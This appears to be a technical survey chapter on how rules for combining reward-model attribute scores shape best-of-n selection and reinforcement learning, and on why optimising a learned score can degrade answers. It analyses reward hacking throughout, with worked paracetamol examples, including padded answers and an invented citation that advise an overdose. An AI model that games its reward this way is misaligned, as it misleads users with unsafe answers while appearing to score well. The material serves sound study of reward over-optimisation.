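Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both need a single number per answer. Best-of-n uses it to choose which answer to return, and reinforcement learning uses it to set how strongly to encourage or discourage each sampled answer. When the attributes disagree, as clarity and accuracy do for the short and dense paracetamol answers, every way of combining the scores, even a plain average, implies a decision about how much of one attribute to give up for the other.

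### How the rule changes the winner

The usual rule is a weighted sum of the attribute scores $s_k$:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)$$

A developer can fix the weights $w_k$ by hand, fit them to people's overall preferences, or let them vary with the prompt. Equal weights give the simple mean that ProbeRM uses. A developer can also use a rule that doesn't sum the scores, such as the minimum, which rates an answer by its worst attribute, or a conjunction, which gives credit only if the answer meets every yes-or-no criterion in a set.

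Suppose the policy also writes a padded answer to the paracetamol question. This answer gives the four-hour gap and all the warnings in plain words, adds advice about rest and fluids, and gives the daily limit as ten tablets. The table compares it with the short and dense answers, using invented scores for a third attribute, coverage.

| Score or rule | Short | Dense | Padded | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
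| Clarity | 4.5 | 1.9 | 4.7 | Padded |
| Accuracy | 4.2 | 4.9 | 2.2 | Dense |
| Coverage | 2.5 | 4.8 | 4.9 | Padded |
| Mean, equal weights | 3.73 | 3.87 | 3.93 | Padded |
| Mean, accuracy counted twice | 3.85 | 4.13 | 3.50 | Dense |
| Minimum | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 | Short |
| Right daily limit and all warnings | 0 | 1 | 0 | Dense |

With equal weights, the answer that recommends an overdose wins because its clarity and coverage make up for the wrong limit. The geometric mean, which Sparrow used for its rule scores, would also rank it first. The dense answer overtakes it once accuracy counts about 7% more than each of the other attributes, so a small change in the weights decides whether the reader gets a safe answer.

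The minimum avoids the overdose but selects an answer without warnings, and it uses only each answer's worst score. Clarity is not among the conjunction's criteria, so it selects the dense answer, which many readers would struggle to follow. If no answer met both criteria, all of them would score 0 and the rule could not rank them.

### Weights learned from overall preferences

Instead of choosing weights, a developer can ask which weights best predict the answers people prefer. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, did this with 13 features, including factuality, readability, level of detail and repetitiveness. They prompted a language model to score each feature separately, then rescaled every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the training data. A logistic regression combined the rescaled scores $z_k$:

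$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k} w_k\,\big[z_k(x,y^+) - z_k(x,y^-)\big]\Big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum as the reward. It has only about a dozen weights to fit, and anyone can read them. When GPT-3.5 scored answers from conversations with an assistant, the largest weights were 0.246 for helpfulness, 0.235 for enough detail and 0.187 for factuality. An answer one standard deviation worse on factuality could make up for it with 0.8 standard deviations more detail. However, the weights explain less than they seem to, because "helpfulness" is itself nearly an overall rating.

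To test the effect of increasing n, Go and colleagues trained two copies of each preference model on separate sets of 10,000 pairs, selected answers with one copy and scored them with the other. For an ordinary reward model, the gap between the two copies' scores widened as n rose to 256. The copies of the compositional model stayed much closer together. This is partly to be expected because the compositional model fits so few weights. Its two copies also used the same feature scores, so they would agree on any mistakes in those scores.

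A second test used a separate reward model as the gold standard. The gap between proxy and gold scores grew with n for every model, but it was smaller for the compositional models and opened later. (The GPT-3.5 version was too expensive to test beyond n = 16.)

With best-of-16, answers chosen by the compositional model beat a random sample 74.2% of the time when Flan-T5-XL scored the features, and 81.0% when GPT-3.5 did. An ordinary reward model built on the same Flan-T5-XL reached 58.8%. On questions from Stack Exchange, the two Flan-T5 versions scored 58.0% and 56.4%, too close to tell which was better. Claude 2 judged all these comparisons, so they don't show that people would prefer the same answers.

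### ArmoRM and weights that depend on the prompt

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that fixed weights are too rigid. Safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and very little when someone wants help with mathematics. Their reward model, ArmoRM, has three parts.

The first is a linear layer with 19 outputs, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, on top of a frozen Llama-3 8B reward model. The researchers fitted it by regression to ratings from eight datasets.

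The second is a gating network, a small neural network that takes the internal vector at the last token of the prompt as input and outputs 19 non-negative weights $g_k(x)$ that sum to 1. Because the answer is not part of the input, all answers to the same prompt get the same weights.

The third part corrects for verbosity. Most of the 19 scores rise with verbosity, and weights that cannot be negative have no way to cancel this. ArmoRM therefore subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others before combining them:

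$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\,\big[s_k(x,y) - \lambda_k\, s_{\text{verbosity}}(x,y)\big]$$

Each $\lambda_k$ is set so that the corrected score has zero rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. If $\lambda_k$ for helpfulness were 0.5, an answer with a helpfulness score of 0.8 and a verbosity score of 0.6 would have a corrected helpfulness score of $0.8 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.5$. The correlation is zero over that dataset as a whole, but it may not be zero among the answers to a particular prompt or among the answers of a policy trained on the score.

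With everything else frozen, the gate trains on ten preference datasets with the Bradley–Terry loss. This is cheap enough for a single graphics card.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its internal vectors and 89.3 for a HelpSteer2 reward model with 340 billion parameters. Most of the gain over the Bradley–Terry model came from difficult chat questions (65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (86.4 to 97.3), while the score on ordinary chat fell slightly. But Wang and colleagues did not report a version with the same 19 outputs and fixed weights, so it is unclear how much the gate contributed.

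### Easy points can pay for a vital failure

The padded paracetamol answer won because a weighted sum lets good scores make up for bad ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines what a policy learns from such a reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions, each with its own checklist of criteria. A judge model decided which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share met, minus deductions for listed faults.

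Training raised the policy's coverage score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, from 26.6 to 32.1, but cut its appropriateness score from 54.1 to 26.0. Coverage is the score on checklists like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, written by physicians, about whether the answer gets the decision right for the particular person, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

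After training, the policy wrote answers four times as long. When the whole prompt was "My baby has a fever", it produced nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. A language model, rather than clinicians, scored appropriateness. However, two judge models from different families also preferred the untrained model's medical answers when they saw no checklist, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%.

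The reward already favoured this behaviour before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescored them. Naming one more concrete item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency. An answer earns a group's weight $W_g$ only if it meets every criterion in the group. With $c_i$ equal to 1 when the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

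$$R = \frac{\sum_g W_g \prod_{i \in g} c_i}{\sum_g W_g}$$

Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, and the policy meets each of the first two 20% of the time, independently. Always meeting the third criterion would earn a third of the group's weight under a weighted sum, but 4% on average under the conjunction, because the other two must also be met. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the whole group's credit.

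The controls separate the effect of the rule from other explanations:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
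| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric, all groups merged into one | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Every change to the way the criteria were combined helped, while shorter answers and different weights made almost no difference. Partial credit and a single holistic score worked as well as requiring every criterion to be met. In all of these versions, no criterion earns points on its own.

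Still, the best of them recovered less than two fifths of the lost appropriateness. When all the groups are merged into one, no other group can make up for a failure, yet appropriateness still reached only 36.9, so compensation between criteria cannot be the whole explanation. The loss may also be partly due to the judge rewarding material nobody asked for. Adding correct but unrequested content to the untrained model's medical answers raised the checklist reward by 22.7 points.

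The effect also depends on the subject. With a weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric, which also rewrites them, recovered 7.5.

### Scores with a wide spread dominate the total

Equal weights don't give attributes equal influence when their scores vary by different amounts. Suppose the scores for one prompt have a standard deviation of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.3 for clarity, and the two are uncorrelated. Their sum then has a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy and 0.20 with clarity, so selecting or training on the sum is close to using accuracy alone.

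Ordinary GRPO has this problem because it adds the scores first and normalises the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reverse the order. They normalise each attribute's scores separately and only then add the results:

$$A(y) = \sum_k w_k\, Z_k(y), \qquad Z_k(y) = \frac{s_k(y) - \mathrm{mean}(s_k)}{\mathrm{std}(s_k)}$$

A final normalisation over the whole training batch keeps the advantages from growing as developers add attributes.

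This also preserves information that GRPO loses. For example, two answers might be scored on two yes-or-no rewards, with the worse answer earning neither. GRPO gives the answers advantages of 0.71 and −0.71 whether the better one earns one reward or both. GDPO gives the same advantages when the better answer earns one reward, but doubles them to 1.41 and −1.41 when it earns both.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to call software tools reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO (averages over five runs). In mathematics, another small model was rewarded for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. GRPO lowered its accuracy on the AIME competition from 29.8% to 23.1%, while GDPO kept it at 29.4% and cut the share of overlong answers from 91.5% to 6.5%. These rewards came from fixed checks. With learned scorers, separate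 normalisation has a drawback, because an attribute on which the answers barely differ gets as much influence as one on which they differ widely, even if the small differences are noise.

### Penalising uneven scores

Normalising each score leaves the compensation problem in place. An answer 1.5 standard deviations above average on clarity and 1.5 below on accuracy has a mean of 0, the same as an answer that is average on both. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, replace the mean of the $M$ normalised scores with a soft minimum:

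$$A(y) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} e^{-\kappa Z_k(y)}\right) \approx \bar{Z}(y) - \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_k\big(Z_k(y)\big)$$

The approximation, which holds when $\kappa$ is small or the scores are close together, shows that the rule penalises variance among an answer's attribute scores. The rule approaches the mean as $\kappa$ approaches 0 and the minimum as $\kappa$ grows. The uneven answer scores −0.86 at $\kappa$ = 1, −1.15 at $\kappa$ = 2 and close to −1.5 when $\kappa$ is very large, while the average answer scores 0 for every $\kappa$.

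Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on medical questions with 5 to 17 yes-or-no criteria each. The table gives the 14B model's HealthBench scores at the best checkpoint (saved version of the model) and at the end of training, averaged over five training runs.

| Rule | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (GRPO) | 0.232 | 0.039 |
| One score for the whole list (GRPO) | 0.242 | 0.143 |
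| Mean of normalised scores (GDPO) | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Mean minus variance penalty | 0.222 | 0.153 |
| Soft minimum (RVPO) | 0.254 | 0.217 |
| Minimum | 0.243 | 0.157 |

The soft minimum's main advantage is that the policy deteriorated less late in training. Its lead at the best checkpoint is small, and the 7B model scored almost the same with it as with the weighted sum (0.214 and 0.213). The results are also sensitive to $\kappa$, which the researchers chose using the 7B model's scores on HealthBench itself. In single runs, raising $\kappa$ from 0.5 to 2 during training gave a final score of 0.204, while raising it from 1 to 2 gave 0.000. The overall HealthBench score is similar to the coverage measure that rose in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* while appropriateness fell, so a higher score doesn't show whether the medical advice improved.

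GDPO did worse here than the ordinary weighted sum, possibly because the researchers applied the weights before normalising the scores. They multiplied each criterion's score by its priority, such as 1.0 for essential and 0.3 for optional. Tripling a score also triples its standard deviation, so normalising cancels the weight. When they applied the weights afterwards, GDPO's final score with the 7B model rose from 0.026 to 0.213, slightly above the soft minimum's 0.204. Each figure comes from a single run, but the comparison suggests that applying the weights after normalising might provide much of the soft minimum's benefit.

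Rules based on the lowest score can give an unreliable scorer too much influence, because it will often produce the lowest score by chance. Montero and colleagues flipped half of one criterion's verdicts at random, which made them pure noise. That criterion's influence rose to 2.1 times an equal share under the strict minimum and 1.2 times under the soft minimum. Neither increase had a detectable effect on HealthBench scores.

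### When a larger weight lowers its own attribute

Raising an attribute's weight can improve that attribute, as Wu and colleagues found with relevance, but it doesn't always. In the mathematics experiments, staying under the length limit was much easier than solving the problem, and the policy learned it first. Liu and colleagues found that cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often a 7B model exceeded the limit, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect.

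Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the weight on length also had a more predictable effect under this rule.

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, found a stranger result when they trained language models to turn written descriptions into business process diagrams. Automated formulas scored each diagram from 0 to 1 on syntactic quality (following the rules of the notation), pragmatic quality (ease of reading) and semantic quality (matching a reference diagram of the process). They compared equal weights with weights of 3:1:1 in favour of each attribute in turn. The table shows how each attribute's score changed when it was favoured.

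| Attribute with triple weight | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | −0.264 | −0.001 |
| Pragmatic | −0.120 | +0.023 |
| Semantic | −0.027 | −0.019 |

Only one of the six attempts worked. When semantic quality had triple weight, Qwen's semantic score fell by 0.019 and its pragmatic score rose by 0.038. Rombach and colleagues suggest that pragmatic quality is the easiest to improve because a policy only has to draw simpler diagrams. They also point out that if the four diagrams sampled for a prompt hardly differ on the favoured attribute, their ranking is mostly noise.

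The small changes are weak evidence because the significance tests compare the outputs of two trained policies and don't account for differences between training runs. Two separately coded versions of the same equal-weight reward produced Llama policies that differed by 0.059 in syntactic quality, three times the fall in Qwen's semantic score. The 0.264 drop is much larger than this 0.059 difference. In that run, Llama ended up producing similar, poor diagrams whatever the description.

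### Equal weights or learned ones

Rombach and colleagues recommend equal weights unless there is strong evidence for something else. Wang and colleagues and Go and colleagues favour learning the weights from preferences. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to both approaches because equal weights ignore differences in how reliable the scores are, while a gating network that learns the weights needs extra training data and makes it hard to see which attributes matter.

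Their own method weights ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, by how widely the ratings for each rule are spread. They measure the spread as the entropy $H_k$ of the ratings and set

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/2}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/2}}$$

A rule whose entropy is one nat higher than another's gets about 61% of the other's weight. Higher-entropy rules get less weight because their ratings tended to be less accurate at picking the answer people preferred. Across the ten rules, entropy and this accuracy had a correlation of −0.93 on a combined set of about 70,000 answer pairs.

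This is one of the few direct comparisons of weighting methods on the same attribute scorer. On RewardBench's safety questions, random weights reached 84.2% accuracy, equal weights 85.5%, an ArmoRM-style gate 86.0% and entropy weights 88.5%. Nearly all of the entropy weights' lead over equal weights came from one of the five question sets, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different base model, equal weights (77.7%) did worse than random ones (80.6%), and entropy weights again did best (83.1%).

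The method may not carry over to attributes such as clarity. Most answers comply with a safety rule, so a good scorer gives nearly all of them the same high rating, and its ratings have low entropy. A good clarity scorer should use its whole range, and the method would penalise it for doing so. Li and colleagues' theoretical argument doesn't remove this difficulty. They assume that a rule with maximum entropy cannot tell better answers from worse ones, but evenly spread ratings, which have maximum entropy, can rank answers perfectly.

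The evidence for learned weights comes mainly from ranking or selecting existing answers, where the gate beat equal weights by only half a point. The evidence for equal weights comes from training, where the policy can exploit whichever attribute is easiest, but it covers one task with automated scores. None of these studies trained policies with equal and learned weights on the same attribute scorers and then asked people to compare the answers. Learned weights can also reproduce the raters' priorities, such as the light penalty for factual errors that Hosking and colleagues found among crowdworkers.

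## Why optimising a learned score can make answers worse

Best-of-n and training both optimise a single learned score, whichever rule combines the attribute scores. This score can rise faster than quality because selecting for high scores also favours answers that are overrated by chance. Chance errors alone make the score too optimistic without making the answers worse. Answers can get worse when a few unusual bad ones receive high scores, or when optimisation sacrifices qualities that the score leaves out. A better scorer reduces the chance errors and may catch the unusual answers, but even a perfect clarity score doesn't measure whether a medical answer gives the right dose.

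### High scores are partly luck

Suppose an answer's score $s$ is its true quality $q$ plus an independent error $e$, and that both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Choosing the highest score favours good answers, but it also favours answers whose errors happen to be positive. Gao and colleagues give the average quality of an answer with a given score:

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}\, s = \frac{s}{2}$$

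Answers that score 3 therefore have an average quality of 1.5, and the rest of their score is luck. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated the item's value.

Luck of this kind inflates the score but doesn't make the answers worse. Best-of-16 raises the average score by 2.50 and the average quality by 1.25. If the error had three times the variance of quality, only a quarter of the gain in score would be a gain in quality, but average quality would still rise with every extra sample. Gao and colleagues note that under these assumptions the gold score has to rise whenever the proxy score does. In their own experiments the gold score eventually fell, so something other than luck must have lowered it.

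### Rare answers that fool the scorer

A learned scorer's errors can be extreme, and they can be larger for unusual answers than for ordinary ones, whereas normally distributed errors are rarely extreme and are no larger for unusual answers. The scorer's training pairs contain few unusual answers, so training does little to correct its scores for them. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has learned to reward length and therefore overrates answers far longer than any it was trained on.

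Suppose one paracetamol answer in 200 cites an invented NHS update that allows ten tablets a day, and that an accuracy scorer always ranks this answer first because of the official-looking citation. Give it a true quality of −5, which is five standard deviations below the average answer. All the other answers follow the normal model above. If $m_n$ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, the average quality under best-of-n is

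$$0.995^n \cdot \frac{m_n}{\sqrt{2}} \;-\; 5\,\big(1 - 0.995^n\big)$$

The first term covers the cases where no sample is the rare answer, and the second covers the cases where at least one is.

| Samples | Quality without the rare answer | Chance of drawing the rare answer | Quality with the rare answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.5% | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 2.0% | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 7.7% | 0.77 |
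| 64 | 1.66 | 27.4% | −0.17 |
| 256 | 2.00 | 72.3% | −3.06 |

Quality peaks at about 0.79 near n = 11. By n = 64, the returned answer is worse on average than a single unselected sample, although its score is higher than at any smaller n. Each extra sample brings less benefit than the last, but the chance of drawing the rare answer grows almost in proportion to n at first.

An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the problem. On pairs of ordinary answers, this scorer picks the better one 75% of the time. Only about 1% of random pairs include the rare answer, so counting those pairs lowers the accuracy to 74.3%, and a test on 1,000 pairs could not reliably detect that difference. Improving the scorer on ordinary answers wouldn't help much. Even if it ranked all of them perfectly, the average quality at n = 256 would be −2.83.

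### Attributes the scorer does not measure

The clarity score for the crisp paracetamol answer is accurate, because the answer is clear. A policy that produces more answers like it improves on clarity, which is what the score measures, but becomes more dangerous.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this problem with a general mathematical model. A person cares about $L$ attributes, but an optimiser's objective includes only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. Utility $U$ rises with every attribute, but a shared limit, $C(s) \le 0$, prevents them from all increasing forever. In the paper's example, a recommendation system has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100.

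The best possible state sets each attribute to 5, for a utility of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, the final utility depends on how many attributes the objective includes:

| Attributes in the objective (equal weights) | Value of each included attribute | Value of each omitted attribute | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.0 | 5.0 (none omitted) | 20.0 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |
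| 1 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

The omitted attributes end at zero because any resources used on them could have gone to the included ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

Their main theorem concerns how bad the outcome can get. It says that optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes utility below any level one cares to name, provided that these conditions hold:

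- Utility and the shared limit are continuous and increase with every attribute, so gains in one attribute must eventually come at the expense of another.
- For every level of utility, the feasible states that reach that level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do the damage.
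- The optimiser pushes its objective all the way to the highest achievable value, or without limit if there is no highest value.

The boundedness condition is also necessary. Without it, some incomplete objective can be optimised completely while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. Diminishing returns can meet this condition, because each further gain in an included attribute is then worth less than the loss needed to achieve it.

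The theorem applies whether the objective omits one attribute or nearly all of them. A scorer for a single attribute is the extreme case ($J = 1$), because the policy can sacrifice everything else the reader cares about to raise that one score. Leakage between attribute scores, otherwise a defect, offers some accidental protection here. For example, an accuracy score that also falls when the text becomes confusing will stop the policy from sacrificing clarity entirely.

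The theorem's conditions are a debatable fit for language models. The attributes of an answer do share a limit, because a reader will take in only so much text. But a policy usually starts well inside that limit, where it can improve several attributes together. Neither best-of-16 nor a short training run optimises completely, and quality on a five-point scale cannot fall without bound. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect that prolonged optimisation on one attribute will make answers worse, but it doesn't predict when that will start. In a nearly direct test, Wu and colleagues trained without their factuality scorer, and factual errors became more common.

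### The measured rise and fall

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the whole curve carefully, in 2022 experiments with GPT-3 models. Most runs used a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, and a large reward model served as the gold standard. They expressed the results in terms of $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the divergence from the original policy. The best of n normal draws lies roughly $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the mean, and the divergence of best-of-n grows like $\log n$, so the simple luck model predicts a score gain proportional to $d$.

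The gold score has one fitted formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning. Each formula starts from zero at the original policy and has its own values of the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. Setting each formula's derivative to zero gives the position of its peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ | $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ |
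| Peak at $d$ = | $\alpha / 2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$ | $\beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score would peak at $d = 2$. This is a divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples to reach. The reinforcement-learning formula fails very close to the original policy, where its slope is infinite.

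Gao and colleagues suggest that the two constants reflect different causes. In their account, luck lowers $\alpha$ by making the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy from the start. They attribute $\beta$, the term that eventually lowers the gold score, mostly to answers unlike those in the scorer's training data. This explanation fits the rare-answer example, but they didn't test it separately.

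The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. But the curve is smooth only when averaged over many questions. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that a small proxy model scored highest among ten samples was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, it was an answer about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

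The researchers then varied the set-up to see what moved the peak:

- **Scorer size.** Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked higher and the decline was slower. For reinforcement learning they could use the same $\alpha$ for every size.
- **Preference data.** More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size were barely better than chance. Going through the same data four times brought no improvement, while four times as much data brought a substantial one.
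- **Policy size.** A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion one because it started from a better position. Both peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.
- **KL penalty.** A penalty raised the proxy score that the policy reached at a given divergence, but not the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

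The constants were fitted to old models, and the experiments don't measure any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want. The same general shape has since appeared in a different kind of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts. They used DPO and two related methods that have no separate reward model. With a loose KL constraint, the models' win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked after about a quarter of the training data and then fell. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, though a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well. Over-optimisation can therefore happen without a separate reward model, because the policy still learns from a limited set of preferences and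 can overgeneralise from them.

### Counting preference data as well as divergence

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one, based on the problem of choosing the best of many normal draws when the only information comes from pairwise comparisons. If the quality of the possible answers has standard deviation $\sigma$, the improvement over the original policy is at most

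$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the KL divergence the policy is allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

Each argument of the minimum is a separate limit. A policy that moves $K$ nats can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, even with perfect information. The other limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and the dataset gives no reason to prefer any of the rest. The best of that many draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ above average. The proof allows any use of the comparisons, so no way of training a scorer can avoid this second limit. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of the bound, including when the preference labels are noisy.

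Gao and colleagues' formulas require measuring the peak for each scorer, whereas the new formula ties it to the amount of data. With 100,000 comparisons and $p$ = 0.01, the data limit is 7.6 nats. Divergence beyond that cannot raise the bound, and it gives the policy more room to exploit the scorer's errors. Doubling the dataset raises the limit by only 0.7 nats. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the maximum gain by just 37%.

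To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then chose from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded each proxy's highest average gold score across all values of $n$. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. The pattern also held when they randomly reversed about a third of the labels, and when they reweighted the sampled answers to imitate KL-penalised training.

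This is good evidence that returns to preference data diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A line in $\log M$ without the square root explained 99.0% of the variation for the same proxy, and did slightly better than the formula when the labels were noisy. The experiment added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The greater variety of prompts may therefore explain as much of the gain as the number of comparisons does. Aouad and colleagues didn't test human preferences or policies whose weights had changed. Developers also can't measure $p$ directly, so the formula is a guide to how the safe amount of optimisation grows with data, but can't be used to calculate the n at which to stop.

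### How often the curve can turn

Quality need not rise before it falls. Khalaf and colleagues describe four possible outcomes as optimisation increases, depending on how true quality changes with the proxy score at the two ends of the scale:

| Outcome | Among the lowest-scoring answers | Among the highest-scoring answers |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Quality rises with the score | Quality rises with the score |
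| Reward hacking: better, then worse | Quality rises with the score | Quality falls as the score rises |
| "Reward grokking": worse, then better | Quality falls as the score rises | Quality rises with the score |
| Immediate decline | Quality falls as the score rises | Quality falls as the score rises |

Under their theorem, average true quality changes direction at most once as optimisation increases. The theorem assumes that true quality is bounded, that every answer has a distinct score, and that more optimisation always shifts probability smoothly towards higher scores. Formally, the last assumption requires the distributions to have a strictly increasing likelihood ratio, and the derivative of their log-density with respect to the amount of optimisation to increase with the score. Best-of-n and the ideal policy for the KL-penalised objective both meet these two requirements. If the theorem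 holds, a developer who finds a peak in average true quality doesn't need to look for another.

As stated, though, the theorem is too strong. Let $r(u)$ be the average true quality of answers at percentile $u$ of the score, and let $f(n)$ be the average quality under best-of-n. Integrating by parts gives

$$f'(n) = \int_0^1 r'(u)\, u^n \log(1/u)\, du$$

As $n$ grows, $u^n$ puts more weight on higher percentiles. Therefore $f$ can have no more turning points than $r$, which guarantees that $f$ has at most one only if $r$ has at most one.

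A scorer with two faults can break the rule. Suppose answers are good (worth 1) between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the score and above the 99.9th, and bad (worth 0) everywhere else. A single sample is good 40% of the time. The share of good answers rises to 61% at n = 3, falls to 5% at n = 50 and rises to 63% at n = 1,000, changing direction twice.

The rare-answer example satisfies the corrected condition. Quality rises with the score up to the 99.5th percentile and then drops, so there is one peak. The same may be true of many scorers whose main weakness is at the top of the range, but a developer has to check this for each scorer. Even then, the signs at the two ends of the scale are not always enough to predict the outcome. If quality starts falling at a low enough percentile, the peak comes before n = 1, and even a second sample lowers average quality.

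### Errors among the highest-scoring answers

In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues ask which of a scorer's mistakes matter most, using the ideal policy for the KL-penalised objective. They measure an answer's true quality as its percentile among the original policy's answers and assume that the scores, too, are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If $q(u)$ is the true percentile of the answer at score percentile $u$, the trained policy beats the original one with probability

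$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\beta\,\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big)}$$

where $\beta$ is again the strength of the KL penalty. The divergence depends only on $\beta$, so two scorers that rank the answers differently lead to policies equally far from the original. The exponential gives mistakes near the top of the score far more weight than mistakes near the bottom. At $\beta$ = 0.1, the top tenth of scores receives 63% of the weight and the bottom tenth less than 0.01%.

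Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region, and that a scorer which ranks the best answers correctly can be wrong about most of the others. Putting numbers into their formula supports this, but it also shows that two kinds of error at the top have very different effects:

| Scorer | Win rate at 1.3 nats | Win rate at 3.6 nats |
|---|---|---|
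| Ranks every answer correctly | 90% | 99% |
| Ranks the best 10% correctly and the rest in reverse | 64% | 99% |
| Ranks the best 10% in reverse and the rest correctly | 89% | 91% |
| Puts the worst 0.5% above all the others | 86% | 60% |

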